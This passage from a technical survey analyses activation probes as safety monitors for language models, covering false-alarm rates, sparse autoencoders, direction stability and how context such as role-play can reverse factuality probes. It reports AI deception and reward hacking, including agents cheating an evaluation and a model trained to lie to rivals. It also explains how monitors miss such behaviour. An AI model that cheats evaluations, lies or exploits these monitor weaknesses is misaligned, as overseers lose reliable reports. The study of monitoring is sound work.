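The 1,036 directions also cover fewer than 1,036 separate dimensions. In Qwen, four dimensions accounted for half of the variation among the directions, and 46 accounted for 90%. The strongest dimension accounted for 24% and ran from good to bad, much like the evaluative dimension that Kozlowski and Boutyline found in everyday adjectives. In the earlier example, a risk shifts the activations by 3 standard deviations in a random direction within 100 equally noisy dimensions. Ten directions captured 10% of the shift's squared length. If the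 46 dimensions lay within those 100, they would capture 46%. The best combination of scores would then catch 39% of cases at a 1% false positive rate, up from 8% with ten directions. But a developer who doesn't know that combination and only checks whether the scores are unusual overall would catch about 3%.

### The cost in false alarms

As with the 16 deception probes, false alarms add up across monitors. If n monitors make independent errors and each flags a share p of harmless cases, the share that triggers at least one alarm is

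1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1%, ten monitors together flag 9.6% of harmless cases, and 1,036 flag nearly all of them. The table also gives the stricter threshold that keeps the total at 1%. The last column shows the share of cases of its own risk that a monitor catches at that threshold, again with a shift of 3 standard deviations.

| Monitors | Harmless cases flagged at 1% each | Rate per monitor for 1% in total | Threshold (standard deviations) | Share of its own risk caught |
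|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% |
| 1,036 | over 99.99% | 0.001% | 4.27 | 10% |

A longer list is still sometimes worth using. If it has a direction that exactly matches a risk, it catches more cases than the short list of ten when the short list's closest direction is more than 53° away. The longer list's disadvantage is also smaller for strong signals, since even the strictest threshold in the table catches a risk that shifts its score by 6 standard deviations 96% of the time.

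Such a threshold is hard to set. At a rate of 0.001%, a monitor raises about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless cases, so a developer would need about a million harmless cases to see ten. If the scores have heavier tails than a bell curve, a threshold calculated from their mean and standard deviation will produce more false alarms than planned.

### Correlated scores and joint decisions

Real monitors don't make independent errors, and the overlap between their directions reduces the share of harmless cases flagged. If every pair of the 1,036 scores had a correlation of 0.5 on harmless text, and each monitor were set to flag 1% of harmless cases, together they would flag 48%, instead of nearly all as they would with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.16, they would flag about 90%. For comparison, the median cosine between Qwen's direction for warmth and the other 1,035 is 0.163,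 although cosines equal correlations only if the noise is the same in every direction.

Correlation does less to restore detection. Even with a correlation of 0.5, keeping the combined false positive rate at 1% requires a threshold of about 4.06, and each monitor catches about 14% of the cases it is meant to detect, instead of 10%. The developer can measure the combined rate directly, with any correlations included, by running all the monitors on harmless text and counting the cases that trigger at least one.

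Another option is to feed all the scores into one classifier with a single threshold. Beaglehole and colleagues did something similar with scores from different layers. In one test, they used directions learned from hallucinated answers to questions to detect hallucinations more generally. The best logistic probe on a single layer was 71.0% accurate. Combining logistic probes from all layers raised accuracy to 81.8%, and their nonlinear method for finding directions raised it to 84.6%.

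A joint classifier has a limitation that is easy to miss. If it adds up the scores s₁, s₂, … of the directions v₁, v₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, then

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) · activation

The sum in brackets is another direction, so 1,036 monitors with a linear classifier on top are equivalent to one linear monitor. Its weights are learned from labeled examples of harm, so the problem of risks that nobody has labeled remains. The long list may still help when labeled examples are few, because it restricts the classifier to meaningful combinations. A nonlinear classifier can do more, but it also needs labeled examples.

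Developers can also accept more false alarms at the first stage and have a language model check them. Kramár and colleagues report that pairing probes with prompted language models gave the best accuracy at a low cost. In the example with 1,036 independent monitors, accepting alarms on 20% of harmless conversations would lower the threshold to 3.52 and raise detection from 10% to 30%. The language model would then have to read all of those flagged conversations, which would lose part of the savings from using probes.

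Another way to reduce false alarms is to use rules that require several concepts at once. GAVEL does this by combining detectors for small concepts. For example, a developer might write a rule that raises an alarm when an agent deletes data and lacks permission. If each detector flags 10% of harmless cases and their errors are independent, the rule flags only 1% of harmless cases. If a real violation shifts both scores by 3 standard deviations, each detector catches 96% of violations and the rule catches 92%. A single detector with the same 1% false positive rate would catch 75%.

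Such rules also suit the risks Yeh and colleagues raised, which depend on a combination of concepts. The gain shrinks if both detectors respond to the same harmless situations, such as an administrator clearing out old files. Someone also has to write the rules, and a violation that lacks one of the required elements doesn't trigger the alarm. Small concepts still help coverage, because a developer can combine existing detectors to describe a new risk without collecting new examples of it.

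### Looking for anything unusual

Anomaly detection needs no list of risks. The developer records activations on ordinary harmless text and raises an alarm when a new activation is too far from them. A common measure of distance is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation for more if it lies along a direction that normally varies little:

distance = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the harmless activations. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the distance is the sum of the squared deviations. In 100 dimensions, harmless cases have an average distance of 100, with a standard deviation of 14. A risk that shifts the activations by 3 standard deviations in any direction adds 3² = 9 to the average, which is less than the standard deviation of 14.

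The table shows how quickly detection falls as the search widens, assuming that the whole shift lies within the dimensions searched.

| Search | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| One known direction | 75% |
| 10 dimensions | 26% |
| 100 dimensions | 5% |
| 4,096 dimensions | 1.3% |

Larger shifts are easier to find. In 100 dimensions, the same detector would catch about 49% of cases with a shift of 6 standard deviations and 98% with a shift of 9. So anomaly detection can help catch large, unexpected changes that the directions miss, but it is a poor substitute for a direction when the risk is known and its effect is modest.

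An anomaly detector also can't distinguish new harms from new topics. In Qwen, Scherbakov and colleagues found that the activation differences between opposite stories in Mandarin formed a cluster apart from those in the other four languages, with a median AUROC of 0.94. A detector built on one group of languages might therefore flag text in another language just because it is unfamiliar. The detector will also treat a harm as normal if the supposedly harmless reference data contain many unnoticed examples of it.

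### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, like the one that Joad and colleagues used to study refusal, search for the directions themselves. The network has two parts. An encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, almost all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction per feature:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the constant vector b, the directions d₁, d₂, … and the encoder so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original while few features are active. Training uses no concept names, so a language model usually labels each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it most.

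The dictionary could improve coverage because it may include a feature for a risk that nobody had listed. But a developer has to recognize that feature among thousands of others and set an alarm on it. Setting an alarm on every feature would cause too many false alarms, as a long list of directions does. Abdelwahab and colleagues object that the developer can't control which concepts the autoencoder finds and has no guarantee that it separates them. They add that training takes more than a billion examples and has to be repeated for every new model.

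The evidence on detection is mixed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tested classifiers with little training data and on test data unlike the training data. Classifiers trained on each sparse autoencoder feature's highest value in the text did better than probes on the raw activations, which agrees with a 2024 result by Bricken and others. Giving the model a prompt about the detection task before reading its activations also improved on ordinary probes, and it helped most when training data were scarce or the test data were different.

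On the other side, Scherbakov and colleagues cite several papers from 2025 and 2026, including AXBENCH, in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods or failed to recover a model's true features. Several of these researchers also worked on another of the cited papers, so they aren't neutral in the dispute. But staff at Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in interpretability, raised a similar complaint in an interview on the podcast Latent Space. They discussed why classifiers on autoencoder features sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information.

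The results may differ partly because the studies combine tokens differently, so a fair comparison would use the same rule for both kinds of classifier. A classifier trained on the features needs labeled examples, just like an ordinary probe, and the classifier's accuracy on a known harm is not evidence that the dictionary covers unknown ones.

### Putting activations into words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations in words instead of as a list of feature strengths, and the company used them in an audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6. They could improve coverage because a description can include a risk that is on no list. It can also express a combination, such as deleting a file while believing that the user has forbidden it, that would otherwise require several concepts and a rule for combining them.

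A person or model still has to judge which descriptions are alarming. If a language model does this by checking for a fixed set of problems, the monitoring still depends on a fixed list, only at a later stage. The method also takes far more computation than a linear probe. With descriptions of 50 tokens each, covering every token of a 500-token prompt at a single layer would require generating 25,000 tokens. The method is therefore better suited to audits, where an investigator can choose a few activations to examine, than to continuous monitoring.

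A fluent description can also be wrong. The usual test of an autoencoder is how well it reconstructs the original activation, but a description could pass that test and still include false details if they barely worsen the reconstruction. An auditor therefore has to check a surprising description by other means, such as changing the prompt or steering the model and observing what it does.

### Adding concepts as problems appear

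A list of concepts doesn't have to stay fixed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and is describing its own method. It presents the work as a response to a growing problem, and its main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents were trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

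Reward hacking is also one of the 1,036 concepts in *From Stories to Features*, where its direction comes from generated stories. A developer could use such a direction as a first monitor and replace it with a probe trained on real cases once there are enough. The data for adding a concept after an incident costs almost nothing, at 48 cents a pair. However, the developer has to recheck the combined false positive rate after each addition, and the new concept comes too late to help detect the incident that showed it was needed.

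## Estimating the same direction twice

Generated stories make it easy to add a direction to a monitor, but a different set of stories would have given a slightly different direction. Before developers ask whether a direction has changed in a new context or a new model, they need to know how much it changes when only the examples differ. They can measure this by extracting the direction again from other examples of the same kind and calculating the angle between the two directions.

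### Split-half agreement and the bootstrap

To measure split-half agreement, a researcher shuffles the examples, divides them into two halves with no text in common, and computes a direction from each half. The agreement is the cosine between the two directions. Averaging over several random splits makes the figure depend less on any one split. Because each direction uses only half of the data, the result understates how reproducible the full-data direction is.

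In the bootstrap, the researcher draws n examples at random, with replacement, from the original n, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The researcher computes a direction from this resample, repeats the procedure perhaps 200 times, and checks how much the directions vary. Because each resample is as large as the original sample, the method suits small datasets, where half of the examples would be too few.

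Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance. This baseline is too easy to beat if the noise in the estimates lies in far fewer dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1. For a fairer baseline, a researcher can shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" and run the whole extraction twice on the shuffled data.

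The two estimates also need separate sets of contrasting examples. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six different concepts, including grammaticality, tense and topic. The average cosine between the directions was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, but 0.53 when all six shared one set of 40 neutral sentences. A split-half test that divides the harmful prompts but reuses the harmless ones could therefore show substantial agreement even if the two estimates have little in common besides the harmless prompts.

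### How agreement grows with more examples

Scherbakov and colleagues compared repeated estimates for all 1,036 of their concept pairs and measured how well the directions separated new stories. The ranges below cover the median results for three models.

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
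| 250 | not reported | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

With 8 stories per side, the directions already classify fairly well, but two estimates of the same direction are about 65° apart.

A simple model describes how the agreement grows. Suppose that subtracting one example from its opposite gives the true direction v plus random noise with an average squared length of σ². Averaging n such differences leaves v unchanged and divides the noise's squared length by n. In a space with many dimensions, the noise in one estimate is nearly perpendicular to v and to the noise in the other. The dot product of the two estimates is then about |v|², and each has a squared length of about |v|² + σ²/n. Their cosine is

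r(n) = |v|² / (|v|² + σ²/n) = ns / (1 + ns), with s = |v|²/σ²

The number s measures how strong the signal is in a single difference. An agreement of 0.43 at 8 stories gives s = 0.094. With that value, the model predicts an agreement of 0.92 at 128 stories, which matches the results. At 500 stories it predicts 0.98, which is too low. An agreement of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 12°, about twice the observed angle of about 6°.

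A likely reason is a difference in sampling, described in the paper's appendix. For the small samples, the researchers drew the stories for the two sides independently. For the sets of 250 and 500, they kept each story together with its opposite, which has the same setting and characters. Whatever the setting adds to both activations cancels in the subtraction, so less noise remains. A value of s = 0.36 fits both of the larger sets. By this estimate, 34 matched pairs estimate the direction as well as 128 unmatched ones. Two data points for each sampling method are a weak test, but if the explanation is right, 8 matched pairs should give an agreement of 0.74, which is easy to check.

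A developer can also estimate s without a second sample. For a large set, the average squared length of the single differences, divided by the squared length of their mean, is about 1 + 1/s. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured these lengths in Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 datasets, each made up of questions with one answer that shows a particular behavior and one that doesn't. For the behaviors easiest to steer, single differences were about twice as long as their mean, which gives an s of about 1/3. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long, so s was below 1/15. Ten pairs would then give an agreement of about 0.77 for the easiest behaviors and at most 0.40 for the hardest.

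### Why a noisy direction can classify well

In the same model, the cosine between an estimate and the true direction is √r. If two estimates have a cosine of only 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine of 0.66 with the true direction, because their errors point in different directions.

Suppose again that a risk shifts the activations by 3 standard deviations, with equal noise in every direction. Along a direction estimated from 8 stories, the shift is only 1.97 standard deviations. This estimate has an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the true direction, but at a 1% false positive rate it detects only 36% of cases, compared with 75%. Using 128 stories raises detection to 71%. A developer who looked only at the AUROC could stop collecting stories much too early.

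The directions in Scherbakov and colleagues' study lost more accuracy than the model predicts. Given their AUROC at 128 stories, the predicted AUROC at 8 stories is 0.93 to 0.97, which is above the observed range. One probable cause is that activations vary more in some directions than in others, so estimation errors tend to lie in the directions that add the most noise to the scores.

The number of examples needed also depends on the concept. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization were among the slowest 5% of pairs to converge in every model, so some of the concepts most relevant to safety need the most data. A small pilot can identify the slow pairs, because the AUROC with 8 stories had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82, across the 1,036 pairs, with how well directions estimated from larger samples agreed.

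### Comparisons between overlapping samples

Many stability tests compare a sample with a larger set that contains it, which inflates the agreement. Braun drew subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and compared each subset's direction with the one from all 500 pairs. For most datasets the cosine was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150, and Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough. But even if the data were pure noise, the direction from 100 pairs would have a cosine of √(100/500), or 0.45, with the direction from the full set. Under the noise model, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.76 between directions from two separate samples of that size, and 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.86.

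The bootstrap has the same problem when researchers compare each resample with the full-data direction. Reblitz-Richardson made this comparison for six moral themes, such as care versus harm, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each theme's probe had 2,049 parameters and was trained on 32 moral sentences and 32 matched neutral ones. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, but the test sets had at most 16 sentences. Over 200 resamples, the average cosine with the full-data direction was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers. It was above 0.80 in the other ten, with one narrow exception. Reblitz-Richardson treats 0.8 as the threshold for a stable direction.

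For a difference in means, the noise model gives

bootstrap cosine = 1 / √(2 − r)

where r is the agreement between two separate samples. Repeated examples double the squared length of the noise, but the resample still shares much of its noise with the full set. With no signal at all, r is 0 and the bootstrap cosine is still 0.71. A value of 0.80 corresponds to an r of only 0.44, about the agreement that Scherbakov and colleagues found with 8 stories, and 0.74 corresponds to 0.17.

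The conversion is rough here because Reblitz-Richardson trained probes instead of subtracting averages. For a probe that fits all its training data and ignores repetitions, pure noise would give about 0.80. The moral directions aren't pure noise, since the probes worked on new sentences, but passing the 0.8 threshold is little evidence that their angles are accurate. For directions that represent moral dilemmas, which had only 16 training pairs each, Reblitz-Richardson lowered the threshold to 0.7, which pure noise would also have passed. Of 240 combinations of dilemma and layer, 239 passed.

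Sampling noise also lowers the cosine between directions from different datasets. The expected value is

observed cosine = true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the agreements for the two sample sizes. Reblitz-Richardson also computed the six moral directions from an independent dataset, with five short scenarios per theme, in a larger model. Their cosines with the original dataset's directions were 0.07 to 0.21. If r is 0.44 for 32 pairs, the model gives 0.11 for five, so even identical true directions would have an observed cosine of only about 0.22. The low values are therefore weak evidence that the datasets define different directions.

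The same correction applies when a developer compares a direction before and after a model update. If both estimates have an r of 0.80 and their cosine is 0.60, the true cosine is about 0.75. The direction has then turned by about 41°, rather than the 53° implied by the uncorrected cosine.

### Changing the extraction method

More data reduces sampling noise but not the differences between extraction methods. Scherbakov and colleagues gave the models the same stories in five formats, including plain text, a user's message and an assistant's answer. Directions from different formats had an average cosine of 0.90 to 0.98, which the researchers call almost identical. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions estimated from two halves of the same data have a cosine of 0.994 or higher. Some comparisons also switch between the base and chat versions of a model, which may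 account for part of the differences.

The format mattered most for concepts about how an answer is presented, such as verbosity or whether the model mentions its training, and least for emotional and physical contrasts, such as comforting versus tormenting. Across all concepts, ten dimensions accounted for 71–75% of the change between formats, so a new format shifts many directions together. How much a direction depended on the format was almost unrelated to how fast it converged, so a developer has to test both.

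Braun found much larger differences among seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. Cosine similarities between the resulting directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, partly because Braun read the activation at the answer token for some prompt types and at the token before it for others. The directions tended to steer well on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. On individual questions the correlations were weaker, and some were negative. If monitors behave similarly, two directions with equal average performance could flag different cases.

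The estimated direction also depends on how the concept is labeled. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles step by step. They looked for a correctness direction using two labels that could both reasonably be called "correctness", one for whether the model could still reach the target from its current position and one for whether its final answer was right. Directions were most consistent from one token to the next in the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Even there, the difference-in-means directions for the two labels had cosines of only about 0.5, or an angle of about 60°.

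Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied directions for whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint planted in the question. In Gemma-3 12B, the directions for three kinds of hint had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, far above chance. A fourth kind of hint revealed how a grader would score the answer, and its direction had slightly negative cosines with the other three. But the researchers took each direction from the layer where a probe predicted mentions best, which ranged from layer 7 to layer 41, so the directions differed in layer as well as hint. When they built all four directions at one middle layer from templated answers, the average cosine was 0.88, though the templates' shared wording may have raised it.

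They also compared ways of computing the direction from the same questions. The difference in means over the model's own answers and the difference in means over templated answers had a cosine of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, but 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Directions found by adjusting a vector until it produced the desired text were nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines between −0.04 and 0.04. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless found that all of these methods had similar steering effects in Gemma-3 12B, which is expected if many vectors can have the same effect on behavior.

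Two methods can give different directions that are both useful. In the two-dimensional example, a difference in means and a logistic probe were 37° apart because the probe took account of the noise. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, the cosine between the directions from these two methods averaged 0.67 to 0.72, and both directions still worked on a different style of text. A third method, which takes the direction in which the pair differences vary most, gave directions that had cosines of 0.07 to 0.26 with the probes and classified poorly. A low cosine is a reason to test both directions on labeled cases, because the angle alone can't show which is better.

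### Reproducible confounds

A random split can't reveal a problem that affects both halves. Scherbakov and colleagues generated half of their stories with a Qwen model and half with a DeepSeek model, then compared the directions from each. With 500 stories per side from each generator, sampling noise alone would give a cosine of about 0.994 between the two directions. The median cosine was 0.87, an angle of about 30°, although each direction separated the other generator's stories with an AUROC of at least 0.993.

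The noise model can include this effect. Let g be a part of the direction that depends on the generator, perpendicular to v and different for each generator. The agreement between generators is then

r(n) = |v|² / (|v|² + |g|² + σ²/n)

More stories reduce only the last term. As stories are added, the agreement between generators levels off near 0.87, while the agreement between two halves of one generator's stories approaches 1. On this reading, about 13% of each direction's squared length depends on which model wrote the stories. Both generators followed the same instructions, so this comparison can't detect traits that those instructions produced in both sets.

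A direction can converge quickly because of a confound. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, directions converged faster when the two sides of a pair differed more in vocabulary. The similarity of word frequencies between the two sides alone distinguished the 52 slowest pairs from the 52 fastest with an AUROC of at least 0.97. The directions may still represent the concepts, but high agreement between estimates could partly reflect these differences in vocabulary.

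With Braun's prompts, ten pairs were enough on most datasets to produce a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the full-data direction. But these prompts told the model to show or avoid the behavior, so the direction may partly represent the instruction. Similarly, deception probes trained on instructed lies worked less well when the model deceived without being told to.

If Llorente-Saguer hadn't removed the full stops that marked the harmful prompts, two random halves of the data could have produced almost identical directions that detected punctuation. Developers can find some confounds by splitting the data by source instead, with a different author, dataset or generator in each half. This works only if the confound differs between the sources.

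## Experiments that change the context

A deployed monitor scores text in many different contexts. A transformer computes each activation from all the text so far, so the same sentence can produce different activations at the start of a chat and after twenty turns. To test whether scores stay stable across contexts, researchers keep the model and the direction fixed, put different text before the same items, and compare the results.

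### Measuring factuality during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran this test on a direction for factuality, mainly using the chat model Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote yes/no questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by telling the two words apart. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

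The model processed each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them compare both answers, including the one the model wouldn't give. They trained a logistic probe on 90% of the generic questions to separate factual from non-factual answers and kept the rest for testing. Their measure of success was a margin:

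margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over all questions q

a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and φ is the probe's raw score. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual one scores −2, the question adds 4 to the margin. If the context swaps the two scores, the question adds −4. When the margin is negative, the probe tends to score non-factual answers higher than factual ones.

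### Opposite day

The simplest test used a three-turn script. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions followed, each with a false answer, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun.

Before the announcement, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to new science questions. The announcement weakened the separation, and the two examples reversed it. A direction for ethical versus unethical answers reversed as well. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise. Gemma's accuracy on general facts also fell, from 99.0% to 11.8%.

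The probe may have learned which answer the model should give rather than which answer is true. Without special instructions these are the same, so the training data couldn't distinguish them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day script, using factual labels in both cases. The new direction had to separate true from false answers even when the model was supposed to invert its answers. They used this direction in their main conversation experiments.

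### Answers that change sides

The researchers then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, from a 2024 paper by Shanahan and Singler, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The retrained direction still ranked answers to generic questions correctly, but on questions about the conversation's topic, it ranked factual answers below non-factual ones.

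Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, the model also made more mistakes on questions unrelated to chakras, such as whether it is a large language model. The percentages for consciousness are consistent with a set of only 22 questions, so they are rough. The labels on those questions are also open to dispute, because marking "no" as the factual answer to a question about qualia takes a position on machine consciousness. The researchers included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

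During the consciousness conversation, all answers also shifted somewhat toward the non-factual side. The margin can't show such a shift. If the context lowers the factual answer's score from 2 to −1 and the non-factual answer's from −2 to −5, the question still adds 4 to the margin, but a monitor that flags every score below 0 now flags the factual answer too.

Gemma hadn't written either conversation. When the researchers repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it, the result was similar. Representations also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version, though less strongly, and hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter version, which may make less use of its context.

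In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming that they are conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung quickly back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues also added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticized its earlier answers. The margin on chakra questions moved substantially back toward the correct side but didn't fully recover. The margin on generic questions shrank, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

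Fiction had much less effect when the conversation presented it as fiction. The scores barely changed when a user asked for a story about a civilization inside the sun and the model wrote one. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

### Belief, role or a mislabeled probe

One explanation is that the model's belief changed. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea that activations track changing judgments. Bigelow and colleagues asked a model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. They then trained linear probes that accurately predicted these ratings from activations recorded without the rating question. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered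 when he rescued the creatures trapped there. Bigelow and colleagues call such ratings beliefs. Unlike the facts about chakras, though, a story's mood does change as the story unfolds.

If the model's belief had changed, the model would be sincere, so a lie detector should not raise an alarm, but a monitor meant to catch false claims would still miss them.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model represents what fits the role it is playing. The argument between two copies supports this explanation, since it would be odd to say that the model's beliefs change every time the speaker does. The weak effect of stories also supports it, because the model only narrates them. If this explanation is right, a factuality monitor measures what counts as true for the current character. It would miss false claims that suit the character, such as a spiritual guide's claims about chakras,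 and might flag a correction as false.

A third possibility is that the probe never measured truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen in a game where the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true value and the required answer are the same for an ally, so a probe trained only on ally cases gets identical labels for both. They are opposites for a rival, so the probe's AUROC for detecting the required answer in rival cases is 1 minus its AUROC for detecting the true value.

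Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards to play the game, and the model lied in every rival case tested. In its final layer, a probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival cases. A probe trained on both kinds of cases scored 1.000, so the true value was still available. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read a retained copy of the value stated in the prompt.

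If a monitor fails for this reason, better training data may fix it. Lampinen and colleagues tried adding opposite-day examples, and the topic answers still reversed, but those examples remove only one ambiguity. On opposite day, the character still knows that the Earth is smaller than the sun and says otherwise as part of a game. "True" and "true according to the character" therefore have the same labels throughout the retrained probe's data and differ only in conversations like the one about chakras. So the model may be playing a role, and the probe may also be tracking what is true according to the character instead of what is true. Researchers could check this by training a probe with factual labels on some role-playing conversations and testing it on others.

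Retraining a probe for every context can itself create instability. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the game's instructions and trained a new probe on the ally cases of each. The new probes' AUROCs on rival cases ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a frozen probe from another version stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfect on ally cases, but on the same rival cases the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Lampinen and colleagues didn't retrain their probe from turn to turn, so retraining can't explain their reversals.

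### Whether another layer would help

When a model is told to lie, an earlier layer may give a more stable score. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the difference in means between true and false statements, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were roughly parallel when a difference between true and false first emerged, perpendicular in the middle layers, and nearly opposite near the final layer. The same happened when the model was told to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

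Yang and colleagues also found the pattern in a task without lying, where the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right as seen from another person's position. They suggest that the model first represents the plain answer and then transforms it to fit the task. Jayabahu's results are consistent with this. In the game's clearest reversals, probes trained only on ally cases still ranked rival cases perfectly at earlier layers.

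Reading earlier layers may not help with role-playing conversations. Lampinen and colleagues saw the reversals as soon as factuality became reliably readable, over a third of the way through Gemma, and in later layers. They read the activation at the answer itself, which may partly explain the difference.

Ordinary reference material can also change how a model represents truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the activation that leads to a false answer from the one that leads to a true answer, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without. The two resulting vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and most similar in middle layers, and in three models the angle between them grew again in later layers. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted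 the model's stored knowledge than when it agreed. They averaged the angles for single statements, so a direction computed from many statements may change less when a passage is added.

### Steering with a direction from another context

The effect of steering can reverse along with the scores. Lampinen and colleagues computed a second direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the answer would be "yes" or "no". Adding this direction pushed Gemma toward "yes" when there was no earlier text, but toward "no" after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the effect remained roughly as intended. Because this direction comes from a different token than the factuality direction, the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the factuality direction.

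Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how the best steering direction for a concept depends on context. They listed words that express each of 50 concepts and approximated how small changes in the activation affect the probability of each next token. From this they calculated the direction that best promotes the concept in a given context. They did this in eight neutral contexts per concept, in four models. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had cosine similarities below 0.2.

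Different directions could still have similar effects, so Shafran and Geva also applied each direction in another context. They defined a direction's alignment as the correlation between its effect on each possible next token and whether that token expresses the concept. A direction applied in a new context had about 10% to 40% of the alignment of that context's own best direction, with the lowest values in early layers. A poorly aligned direction could make the concept's words less likely, much as steering reversed after the chakras conversation.

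The comparison is strict because each direction was the best one for a single context, whereas a difference in means averages over many contexts. It also tested steering rather than detection. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the part of activation space that most influences the output, median steering scores rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A developer who wants to respond to alarms by steering therefore has to test detection and steering separately in each kind of context.

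### The format of the question

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed only the form of the prompt. They compared vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and singular–plural, in two Llama and two Qwen models, using open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language and multiple-choice prompts for each relation. They began with function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the model's answer. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. In the larger Llama model, vectors from prompts of the same format had an average cosine of 0.90 even when the relations differed, so they mostly represented the format.

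Opiełka and colleagues then built vectors from a different set of heads, chosen because they represent a relation consistently across formats. In one example, they steered the larger Llama to follow "salty" with its antonym. A function vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket. The vectors from the consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when built from the open-ended prompts and 35 points when built from the multiple-choice prompts. These vectors tended to steer less strongly than function vectors when the prompts used to build them had the same format as the prompt being steered, but worked better when the formats differed. The two sets of heads had no top-five heads in common in any of the four models.

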